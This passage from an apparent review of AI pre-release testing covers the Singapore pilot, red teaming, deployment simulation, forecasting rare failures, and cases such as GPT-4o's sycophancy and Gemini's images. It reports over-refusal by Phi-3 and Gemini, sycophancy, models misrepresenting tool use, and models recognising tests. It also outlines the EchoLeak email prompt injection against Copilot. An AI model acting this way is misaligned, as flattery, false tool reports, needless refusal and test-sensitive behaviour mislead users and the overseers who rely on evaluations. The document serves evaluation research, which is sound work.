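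Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a sensible response to unpredictable models and that researchers should help teams do them better. They have a point, because people notice things that scores don't capture. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) similarly reports that when people compared models for their own use, the qualities they felt benchmarks didn't capture were largely the ones they tried out themselves.

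But a vibe check is a poor way to find rare or hidden faults. A few dozen questions will usually miss a rare fault, and testers who pose as a single customer are unlikely to discover, however long they chat, that the system gives another customer's address to anyone who asks for it by order number.

Lack of time and skills also limited what teams did. Expert reviewers were expensive, and some colleagues asked to test found the work boring. One interviewee had found plenty of academic frameworks but none that anyone had tried on a real product, so their team built its own methods. Another said that some teams launched without evaluating the product.

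Larger companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite research by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating their products, and 46.5% reported choosing their measures ad hoc. These figures cover evaluation in general, not only safety, but they come from a company that publishes its own testing guidance.

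### Results that nobody acts on

Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements, which is the most important finding for the link between testing and harm. One team asked a variety of people to try a chatbot, and a young Black woman told them it was patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this and wanted to fix it, but they couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies.

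Numerical scores could be just as unhelpful. One company measured "groundedness", meaning how well the documents given to the chatbot supported the chatbot's answers. An interviewee there asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied.

Sometimes the results came too late. Another interviewee described colleagues' response to problems found near the end of a project: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." After that, he said, the team was stuck with known faults that nobody would ever pay to fix.

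This is direct evidence that a team can test a product, find faults and release it unchanged, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers don't report how many of the 17 had launched with known faults. Many of the problems people described concerned tone or usefulness, which a company might reasonably accept. The same company might still stop a launch if the product leaked someone's address.

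Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams plan how to respond to failures before they start testing. For each part of the product, the team writes down the most likely failure, how they would detect it, and what they could change. When something goes wrong, they change one thing at a time and measure again. If a shop's chatbot quoted the wrong returns deadline, for example, the team could first check whether the software had found the current policy. If it had, the fault would probably lie in how the model read the policy or in the instructions the model received.

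### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

A hospital in Singapore tried a more thorough version of this during the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. Its testers compared the final output with a doctor's version and also checked the facts the model had extracted from each report. They then used ordinary code to determine what the medical guidelines recommended for those facts. If a recommendation was wrong, they could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines.

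AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the whole pilot. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body. The foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 with 17 applications and 16 testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore. The applications included an airport's chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and a bank's system for drafting emails to wealthy clients.

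The pilot is useful evidence about testing methods, but most of the applications it covered had already been released to at least some users. Nine were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for companies' own staff, and most had a person checking the output.

The companies' main concern was accuracy, which came up for 15 of the 17 applications. Security and improper disclosure of data came up for only three each. These priorities may be reasonable for tools that only staff can use, but a public chatbot with access to order records would need different ones.

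Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The companies and testers spent much of this time deciding what to test and how, so most ended up with only a few hundred test cases, though two testing firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred cases are enough to find common faults but, as with the shop's 300 questions about dangerous products, they can't rule out a failure rate much below 1%.

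Even specialists can miscalculate how many test prompts are needed. Catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts, but a co-founder of one testing firm, in a guest article in the foundation's report, puts the number at about 10,000. That many prompts would have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure. A small company that hired a tester would probably have nobody who could spot the mistake.

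The organisers chose not to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it means the report can't show how many faults the testers found, how serious they were or whether anyone fixed them. The foundation also wanted to help create a market for outside testing, and the testing firms hoped to sell their services. The report offers believable practical lessons, especially about difficulties, but no evidence that the testing made the applications safer.

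The pilot led to new guidance, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which the agency published in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies. The kit is voluntary and covers five risks: false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. It advises teams to test the complete application from the outside first, then examine its parts, particularly when the results are disappointing.

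IMDA also tells teams to set their pass marks in the first step, before they run any tests. It offers advice on choosing them but leaves the decision to each organisation. Requiring pass marks in advance is a sensible improvement on guidance that doesn't, but the pilot can't show that it works, because the companies did their testing before the kit existed.

Singapore has continued to pair companies with testers through a "sandbox" that opened in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. If companies in the sandbox use the kit, the organisers could learn much more by asking for the number of serious faults found and the number fixed, which the pilot lacked.

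### Who takes part in red teaming

Developers who bring in outsiders also have to decide which ones to invite. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who organised or took part in red teaming. They also observed three public events, including one at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. One of the two non-profits behind the study had helped host the DEF CON event, so the researchers were not neutral about the value of involving the public.

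The interviewees wanted red teams to combine knowledge of AI, the field where people would use the product, and the users' culture. A doctor who also worked on machine learning pointed out that models could do well on medical exam questions that don't reflect the practice of medicine. At DEF CON, a student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got only a general answer. She could judge the answer at once, which most professional testers could not have done.

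One expert in AI governance objected to the wider recruitment, complaining that companies were using people with no training in testing and asking why anybody should trust their results. Both sides could be right, since the student knew her town but might not know how to attack a database. This supports Microsoft's advice to use a mixed group of testers.

People easily agree that a chatbot has failed if it leaks private information, but find it much harder to agree on whether it represents different viewpoints fairly. Organisations often settle such questions by writing a policy. Singh and colleagues object that public events usually let people criticise a finished system but give them no say in how a company builds it.

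Most interviewees thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other checks. One company's safety specialist said her team did it only for major releases, because repeating it for every new setting would cost too much and slow down experiments. However, small changes can also cause trouble. An auditor said that people trying to break a product don't use it as they would in daily life, so he wanted a second stage of research with real users after release.

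Contracts partly determine what happens to testers' findings. To protect themselves, companies often require outside testers to sign confidentiality agreements, which make it easier to share unfinished models. But testers told the researchers that these agreements discouraged them from speaking publicly. They often chose not to tell the company that had hired them about a safety problem, so that they could write about it later without breaking the agreement. As a result, the company could remain unaware of a fault in its own product.

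Software companies partly solve this problem through coordinated disclosure, where a researcher reports a fault privately and publishes it later. The shop's contract could give testers the right to publish their findings after 90 days, with customers' details removed. One interviewee also suggested that governments and charities should pay some testers, who would then depend less on the companies they criticise.

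### Where the studies agree

Teams in several of these studies had to adapt general material to their own products. Guidebook users wanted examples from their own fields, and one designer working on a medical imaging product found even medical examples too broad. An interviewee in the 2025 study called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. In Singapore, testers used benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, and finding or creating suitable test data was a challenge for 13.

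These accounts come from different years, countries and kinds of product, so the problem is probably common. It also means that most of the work of following a guide comes after reading it. Companies that want their guidance used could publish complete sets of test questions for typical products, such as a shop's chatbot or a clinic's booking assistant, which small teams could adapt instead of starting from nothing.

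Teams also remained unsure what result was good enough. One guidebook user had raised this question about launch, and in 2025 people told van der Maden and colleagues that they couldn't tell whether a score of 40% was good or bad. Companies in the Singapore pilot had similar difficulty because they were often automating work that nobody had automated before, so they had few past results for comparison.

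All of this evidence comes from people interested enough to take part. Yildirim and colleagues interviewed only people who already used the guidebook, and van der Maden and colleagues may have missed teams that had given up on formal testing. Typical practice is therefore probably less careful than these studies suggest. People also have more reason to exaggerate how well they work than to invent failures, so an admission that a team launched with known faults is more convincing than a claim that a guide improved a product.

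Researchers could check some of these accounts without relying on anyone's memory by copying a team's list of known faults on launch day, then testing three months later which ones remain. Doing this at 50 companies would give a reasonable estimate of how many faults found in testing are still there three months after launch.

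## Measurements before and after fixes and after release

A company can measure the effect of a fix by running the same test before and after it. It can also compare its test results with how the product behaves after release. AI companies have published both kinds of measurement, mostly about their own models. Nearly all of these figures are measures of bad outputs, and there is much less evidence on whether harm to people falls.

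### Microsoft's repeated fixes to Phi-3

Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small language models, in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company made the models safer through a "break-fix" cycle. Developers trained a model on examples of safe answers and ran benchmarks, then a separate red team attacked it. The developers turned the weaknesses the red team found into new training examples and repeated the cycle. The platforms' guidance recommends a similar process.

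Microsoft gave the models prompts from its red team before and after several rounds, and the share of harmful answers fell by 75% on average. Microsoft doesn't say who graded the answers in this comparison. In its red teaming of Phi-3 generally, software scored the answers and people checked the scores.

That is a large fall, but the test favoured the fixed models. The red team's findings had shaped the training examples, and Microsoft doesn't report keeping any prompts back for the final measurement. The models may have learned to refuse these requests and similar ones without becoming equally safe against different kinds of request. The "before" models also lacked safety training, so the 75% includes the effect of public safety datasets and doesn't show how much the red team's findings added. Microsoft says repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically can, but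 it gives no figures for a single round.

The safer models also refused many harmless questions. On a public test with 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones, Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the harmful questions and 23% of the harmless ones. A Llama 3 model from Meta refused 82% and 2%, so a model of that period could refuse most harmful questions without refusing many harmless ones.

Some attacks still worked after the fixes. When Microsoft's testers role-played over several messages with a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, it produced violent content, hate speech and fake news in all four languages they tested.

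A shop can avoid the main weakness in Microsoft's comparison by hiding a random half of its test questions from the developers until the end. If dangerous answers fell from 20 to 2 on the questions the developers saw but only from 20 to 12 on the hidden ones, the drop from 20 to 12 would better indicate how much safer the chatbot had become.

### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measurements of the change. The table shows how far the share of unsatisfactory replies fell on each.

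| Type of conversation | Live traffic, compared with the August model | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated grading, compared with the August model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 94% |

OpenAI reported the automated results as the share of good replies. For severe symptoms, for example, that share rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8%.

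The automated figures are the least convincing. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these test sets around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The old model is therefore bound to score badly on them, and a new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would score better.

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their figures don't measure the same change as those in the other two columns. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, which shows how hard the replies are to judge. OpenAI had also asked clinicians from the same network to write ideal replies, and it doesn't say whether any of them later rated the model.

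The live traffic is the best evidence, because real users wrote the messages and OpenAI couldn't have trained the model on them beforehand. But OpenAI published neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error, and it warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had also added crisis hotlines, reminded people to take breaks and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

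All nine figures indicate an improvement, and the update very probably improved ChatGPT's replies, though the size of the improvement is less certain. The new model did slightly worse on a few other tests. For example, its rate of invented answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Difficult prompts can show that a model has improved, but not how often ordinary users will get a bad answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict this before release. They did the work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

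1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated grader estimates how common each known kind of misbehaviour is, and a separate automated search looks for new kinds.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with their predictions.

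The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about the results of a tool.

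They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this test for launch decisions. It covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them forbidden content, so the comparison is limited to those nine.

| Measure | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall, where it changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
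| Correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Gave the better estimate of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 categories | 3 of 9 categories |

Challenging Prompts did little better than chance on the larger changes. Three of its six misses were on extremism, because it found no extremist content from any model.

For a launch decision, the 74% of all predictions that the simulation got right is more relevant than the 92%, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Only four of the 13 larger changes concerned GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine predictions after the models were already in use.

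The method also estimates the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it predicted about 25 hateful replies per 100,000, compared with 18 for the previous model. The actual rate was 39, so the simulation correctly predicted an increase but underestimated the rate by a factor of about 1.6. This is close to the median error of 1.5 times reported in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7.

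The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger than that. The biggest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 35.2 in real use, 21 times as many. A company relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had become about three times as common as with the previous model.

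To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come mainly from the replay system. Differences caused by the replay system explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year.

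Replays are harder when the model uses tools. If the shop replayed a complaint and gave the new model the real refund tool, the model could refund the customer a second time. OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this with 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of earlier tool results. When another model then had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

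OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it to supplement red teaming, not replace it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

### Why it helps to register predictions in advance

Researchers who already know the results can choose the comparison that makes their method look best, even without meaning to. They might drop an awkward category, change the scoring or report only the large changes. A public, dated record of the predictions and planned analysis makes this much harder, because readers can check what the researchers expected and whether they later changed their minds.

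Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay system and registered new predictions on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but the team had not yet looked at the data they would use to check the predictions. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the comparison methods. Both corrections made the comparison less favourable to their own method.

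The registered analysis covered all the categories, including those whose rates had changed little. It also included a simple baseline that assumes every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often treat a p below 0.05 as reasonable evidence of a difference.

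| Version of the predictions | Better than assuming no change | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the results | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the results | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The simulation did not, in any version, give convincingly better estimates than assuming no change. This is partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better estimate in eight.

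The evidence that it beats Challenging Prompts is stronger but not conclusive. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. Without the registration, readers might have seen only the 92%. The test would be well worth repeating on a new model, with predictions made before release and left unchanged until the results are in.

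The researchers had also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's conversations at a rate above about 0.003%, and they found none above that rate. Their search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but they checked this only afterwards, and only for that one, fairly common fault.

### When models recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model could recognise one by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

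Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its behaviour 27% of the time in tests for scheming, 1.2% of the time in tests that tempted it to cheat on tasks, and 0.018% of the time in real conversations.

A model's output may not show that the model has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent.

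Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they could make it behave during tests as it did with real users. The experiment shows that the problem is possible, but the researchers had created it deliberately. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies of other models, in which the effect varied in size and direction. In one study, adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test made little difference to its answers.

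Some test results are already hard to use because models can detect that they are being tested. In 2026, the news outlet Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

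A shop has less reason to worry about a model that schemes, but its tests should still resemble real use. A customer called Test User 7 who asks for 19 other people's addresses in a row is an obvious sign of a test. Testers could give invented customers ordinary names and believable orders, and put the important question in the middle of a routine chat about a late parcel.

### What outsiders and small companies can do

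Deployment simulation works best with recent private conversations, which outside researchers don't have. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

The researchers, also from OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, and were right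 64% of the time.

The predictions were accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm that a product meets a strict limit. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about a tool's results, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, so it would be a poor guide to whether a shop's chatbot will mishandle refunds.

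Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show that the model had identified a statement as false. Hiding the reasoning from the grader made the predictions slightly worse on average, but considerably worse at detecting concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies. Their ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios. This suggests that outsiders could compare different companies' models by replaying conversations. But an OpenAI model did the judging, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. They are also unsure whether the rankings matched because ordinary chats reveal serious dangers or because both methods mainly measure everyday faults.

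The shop's own customer conversations are more useful to it than WildChat. Before it switches to a new base model, it could remove the names and addresses from 5,000 recent chats, replay them with the new model connected to a copy of the order system, and compare the replies with the old ones. A small team could comfortably do this, although the sample could easily miss a fault that affects one chat in several thousand. The shop would need to check that data protection law allows it to use the chats this way.

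Before its first launch, the shop has no chatbot conversations to replay. It could start with old chats between customers and human staff, then replace them with conversations from a small pilot. People may write differently to a chatbot, so the pilot conversations are likely to be more representative of real use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A company may expect a million questions after launch but have time to test only a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate from the smaller test how a model will behave across the larger number of questions.

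Their method relies on the fact that a question can have some chance of causing a failure even when every answer so far has been safe. One question about drain cleaner might get a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and another once in 10,000. The researchers measure this probability for each test question and track how quickly the highest probabilities rise as they add more questions. They assume that the rise will continue in the same way.

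Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions:

| Number of questions | Chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest question |
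|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

The test might well have produced no dangerous answers, yet the forecast is that at least one customer in 100,000 will probably ask a question that gets a dangerous answer fairly often. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest questions, so that one odd question has less influence on the forecast.

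The forecasting method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest questions, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending that line and converting the score back to a probability gives the forecast.

They tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

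A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a rough warning is better than a clean test result that gives no warning. The forecasts also assume that customers will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did, and that attackers won't adapt when an attempt fails. They covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions. The researchers used Claude models that are now well out of date.

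In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model. A developer who can't see these probabilities would have to ask each question hundreds of times and count the failures. The developer could save money by repeating only the questions that seem most likely to produce failures.

### Whether fewer bad outputs mean less harm

OpenAI measured ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, but not what happened to those people. A better reply may lead someone to call a friend or a crisis line, or it may make no difference, and we can't tell which by counting replies.

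A randomised trial in biology shows how far a model's answers and real events can diverge. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory work, which raised fears that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that represent steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

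Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In an earlier survey, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

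The trial doesn't rule out that AI made a difference. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Today's models are also much more capable, and people have had more practice with them.

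But the trial shows that a written test can exaggerate what a model enables people to do. The participants sometimes couldn't get the right information from the model or tell when it was wrong, and some of the work required practical skill. If unrestricted access helped these beginners so little, blocking the same answers would have prevented little harm by people like them. Blocking them might matter much more with an expert or a newer model.

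Other bad outputs lead to harm much more directly. A violent former partner needs no skill to use an address a chatbot gives him. A customer who follows bad advice about cleaning products can be hurt within minutes. Halving the number of such replies should prevent roughly half of the resulting injuries, provided the remaining replies are no more dangerous and people are no more likely to act on them.

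A company can sometimes measure the effect on harm directly by introducing a fix in stages. For example, the shop could switch on a new refund check for a random half of its customers and compare how much money each group obtains through false claims over the next three months. Because the groups are random, a change in the base model or a busy Christmas would affect both equally. The shop shouldn't do this with a fault that could poison someone, because it would knowingly leave half its customers exposed. It would have to fix such a fault for everyone at once and compare reports of injuries before and after, which gives weaker evidence.

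## Case reports of failures that testing missed or caused

Companies sometimes explain in detail how a serious fault got past their tests. These accounts are useful because outsiders rarely see a company's test results, but a company that has just apologised publicly has reasons to play down its mistakes.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

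OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, which it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Test | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Not reported separately |
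| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model felt to use | Some experts thought it seemed slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing; OpenAI had no such test in its launch process | None |

A few experts felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had scored well. OpenAI launched it anyway, mainly because users in the trial had liked it, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

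The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial relied partly on the same ratings, so it was likely to make the model look good.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It hasn't published how many of them received the update or were harmed. OpenAI acknowledges that the model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave. Someone who was really ill might have received a similar reply.

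OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is experts' judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase for users. These changes fit the causes well, but the promise to block launches will be harder to keep when a popular update is ready and only a few experts dislike it.

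A basic test for sycophancy is easy to write. A tester could ask a shop's chatbot whether a ladder rated for 100 kilograms is safe for a man who weighs 120, then ask again after saying that the man is sure it will be fine. If the second answer is more reassuring than the first, the chatbot fails the test.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused the app's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks later. Users had asked for German soldiers from the 1940s and received pictures of Black soldiers, and some requests for a pope had produced pictures of a woman.

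*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had adjusted the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, a footballer. The adjustment didn't account for requests where showing a range of people made no sense. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. So the fault came largely from a safeguard, and Gemini would have scored well on a test that only checked whether its pictures were varied enough.

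Google reviewed the feature internally several times before launch, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024), but it hadn't tested every way the feature might produce unexpected results, which no company could do. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

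The choice of testers may have contributed. In Allyn's NPR radio report *Google races to find a solution after AI generator Gemini misses the mark*, a former Google engineer said the company tested its products on its own staff, who were "in the same bubble". Gemini also blocked requests for pictures of Nazis but accepted them when they were reworded. A test set of a few dozen historical scenes, each worded in several ways, would probably have exposed both problems.

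The pictures offended many people, but it is hard to name anyone they injured. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Google's parent company lost $90 billion in market value, which hurt shareholders but does not measure harm to the public.

Google published its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit on 21 February 2024, one day before it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Outsiders can't tell whether the Gemini team had followed similar advice, so the case is weak evidence about the toolkit. But it shows that a company that can write such guidance can still release a product with a large gap in its tests.

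Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming in a memo that Semafor published in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. In April, he told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming. Google had hoped to let Gemini generate pictures of people again within weeks, but it took until late August. *New in Gemini* announced that the feature was returning, first for paying subscribers, with improved test sets.

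In early March, Brin had estimated that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. Like Microsoft's figure for Phi-3, his estimate is probably a better measure of known faults than of new ones. Google was sensible to wait and then start with a smaller group.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an attacker use indirect prompt injection to make Copilot leak private information. The attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

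Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. On that account, EchoLeak was a hazard but not an incident. Microsoft still classified it as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

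Microsoft's statement didn't cover how it had tested Copilot for such attacks. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried and failed to block them at several points. Microsoft therefore seems to have foreseen the general type of attack but missed a way of combining several weaknesses. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot, far longer than most testers get before a product launches.

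Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It tried a fix in April, but further security problems turned up in May, and Aim waited until June to publish. Gruss considered this very long and thought Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and thanked Aim for reporting it.

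Microsoft also said it was adding more layers of protection. In an article the following month, Microsoft (2025) describes limiting what a successful injection can do, partly by blocking known ways for data to leave its products. It also looks for variants of reported flaws. Microsoft doesn't mention EchoLeak in the article, so it's unclear which of these measures came after it.

A small company can prepare for reports like Aim's. The shop could publish an address for receiving them and decide in advance who may switch off the refund tool while the team works on a fix, so that a known vulnerability isn't left open for five months.

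### Sexualised images made with Grok

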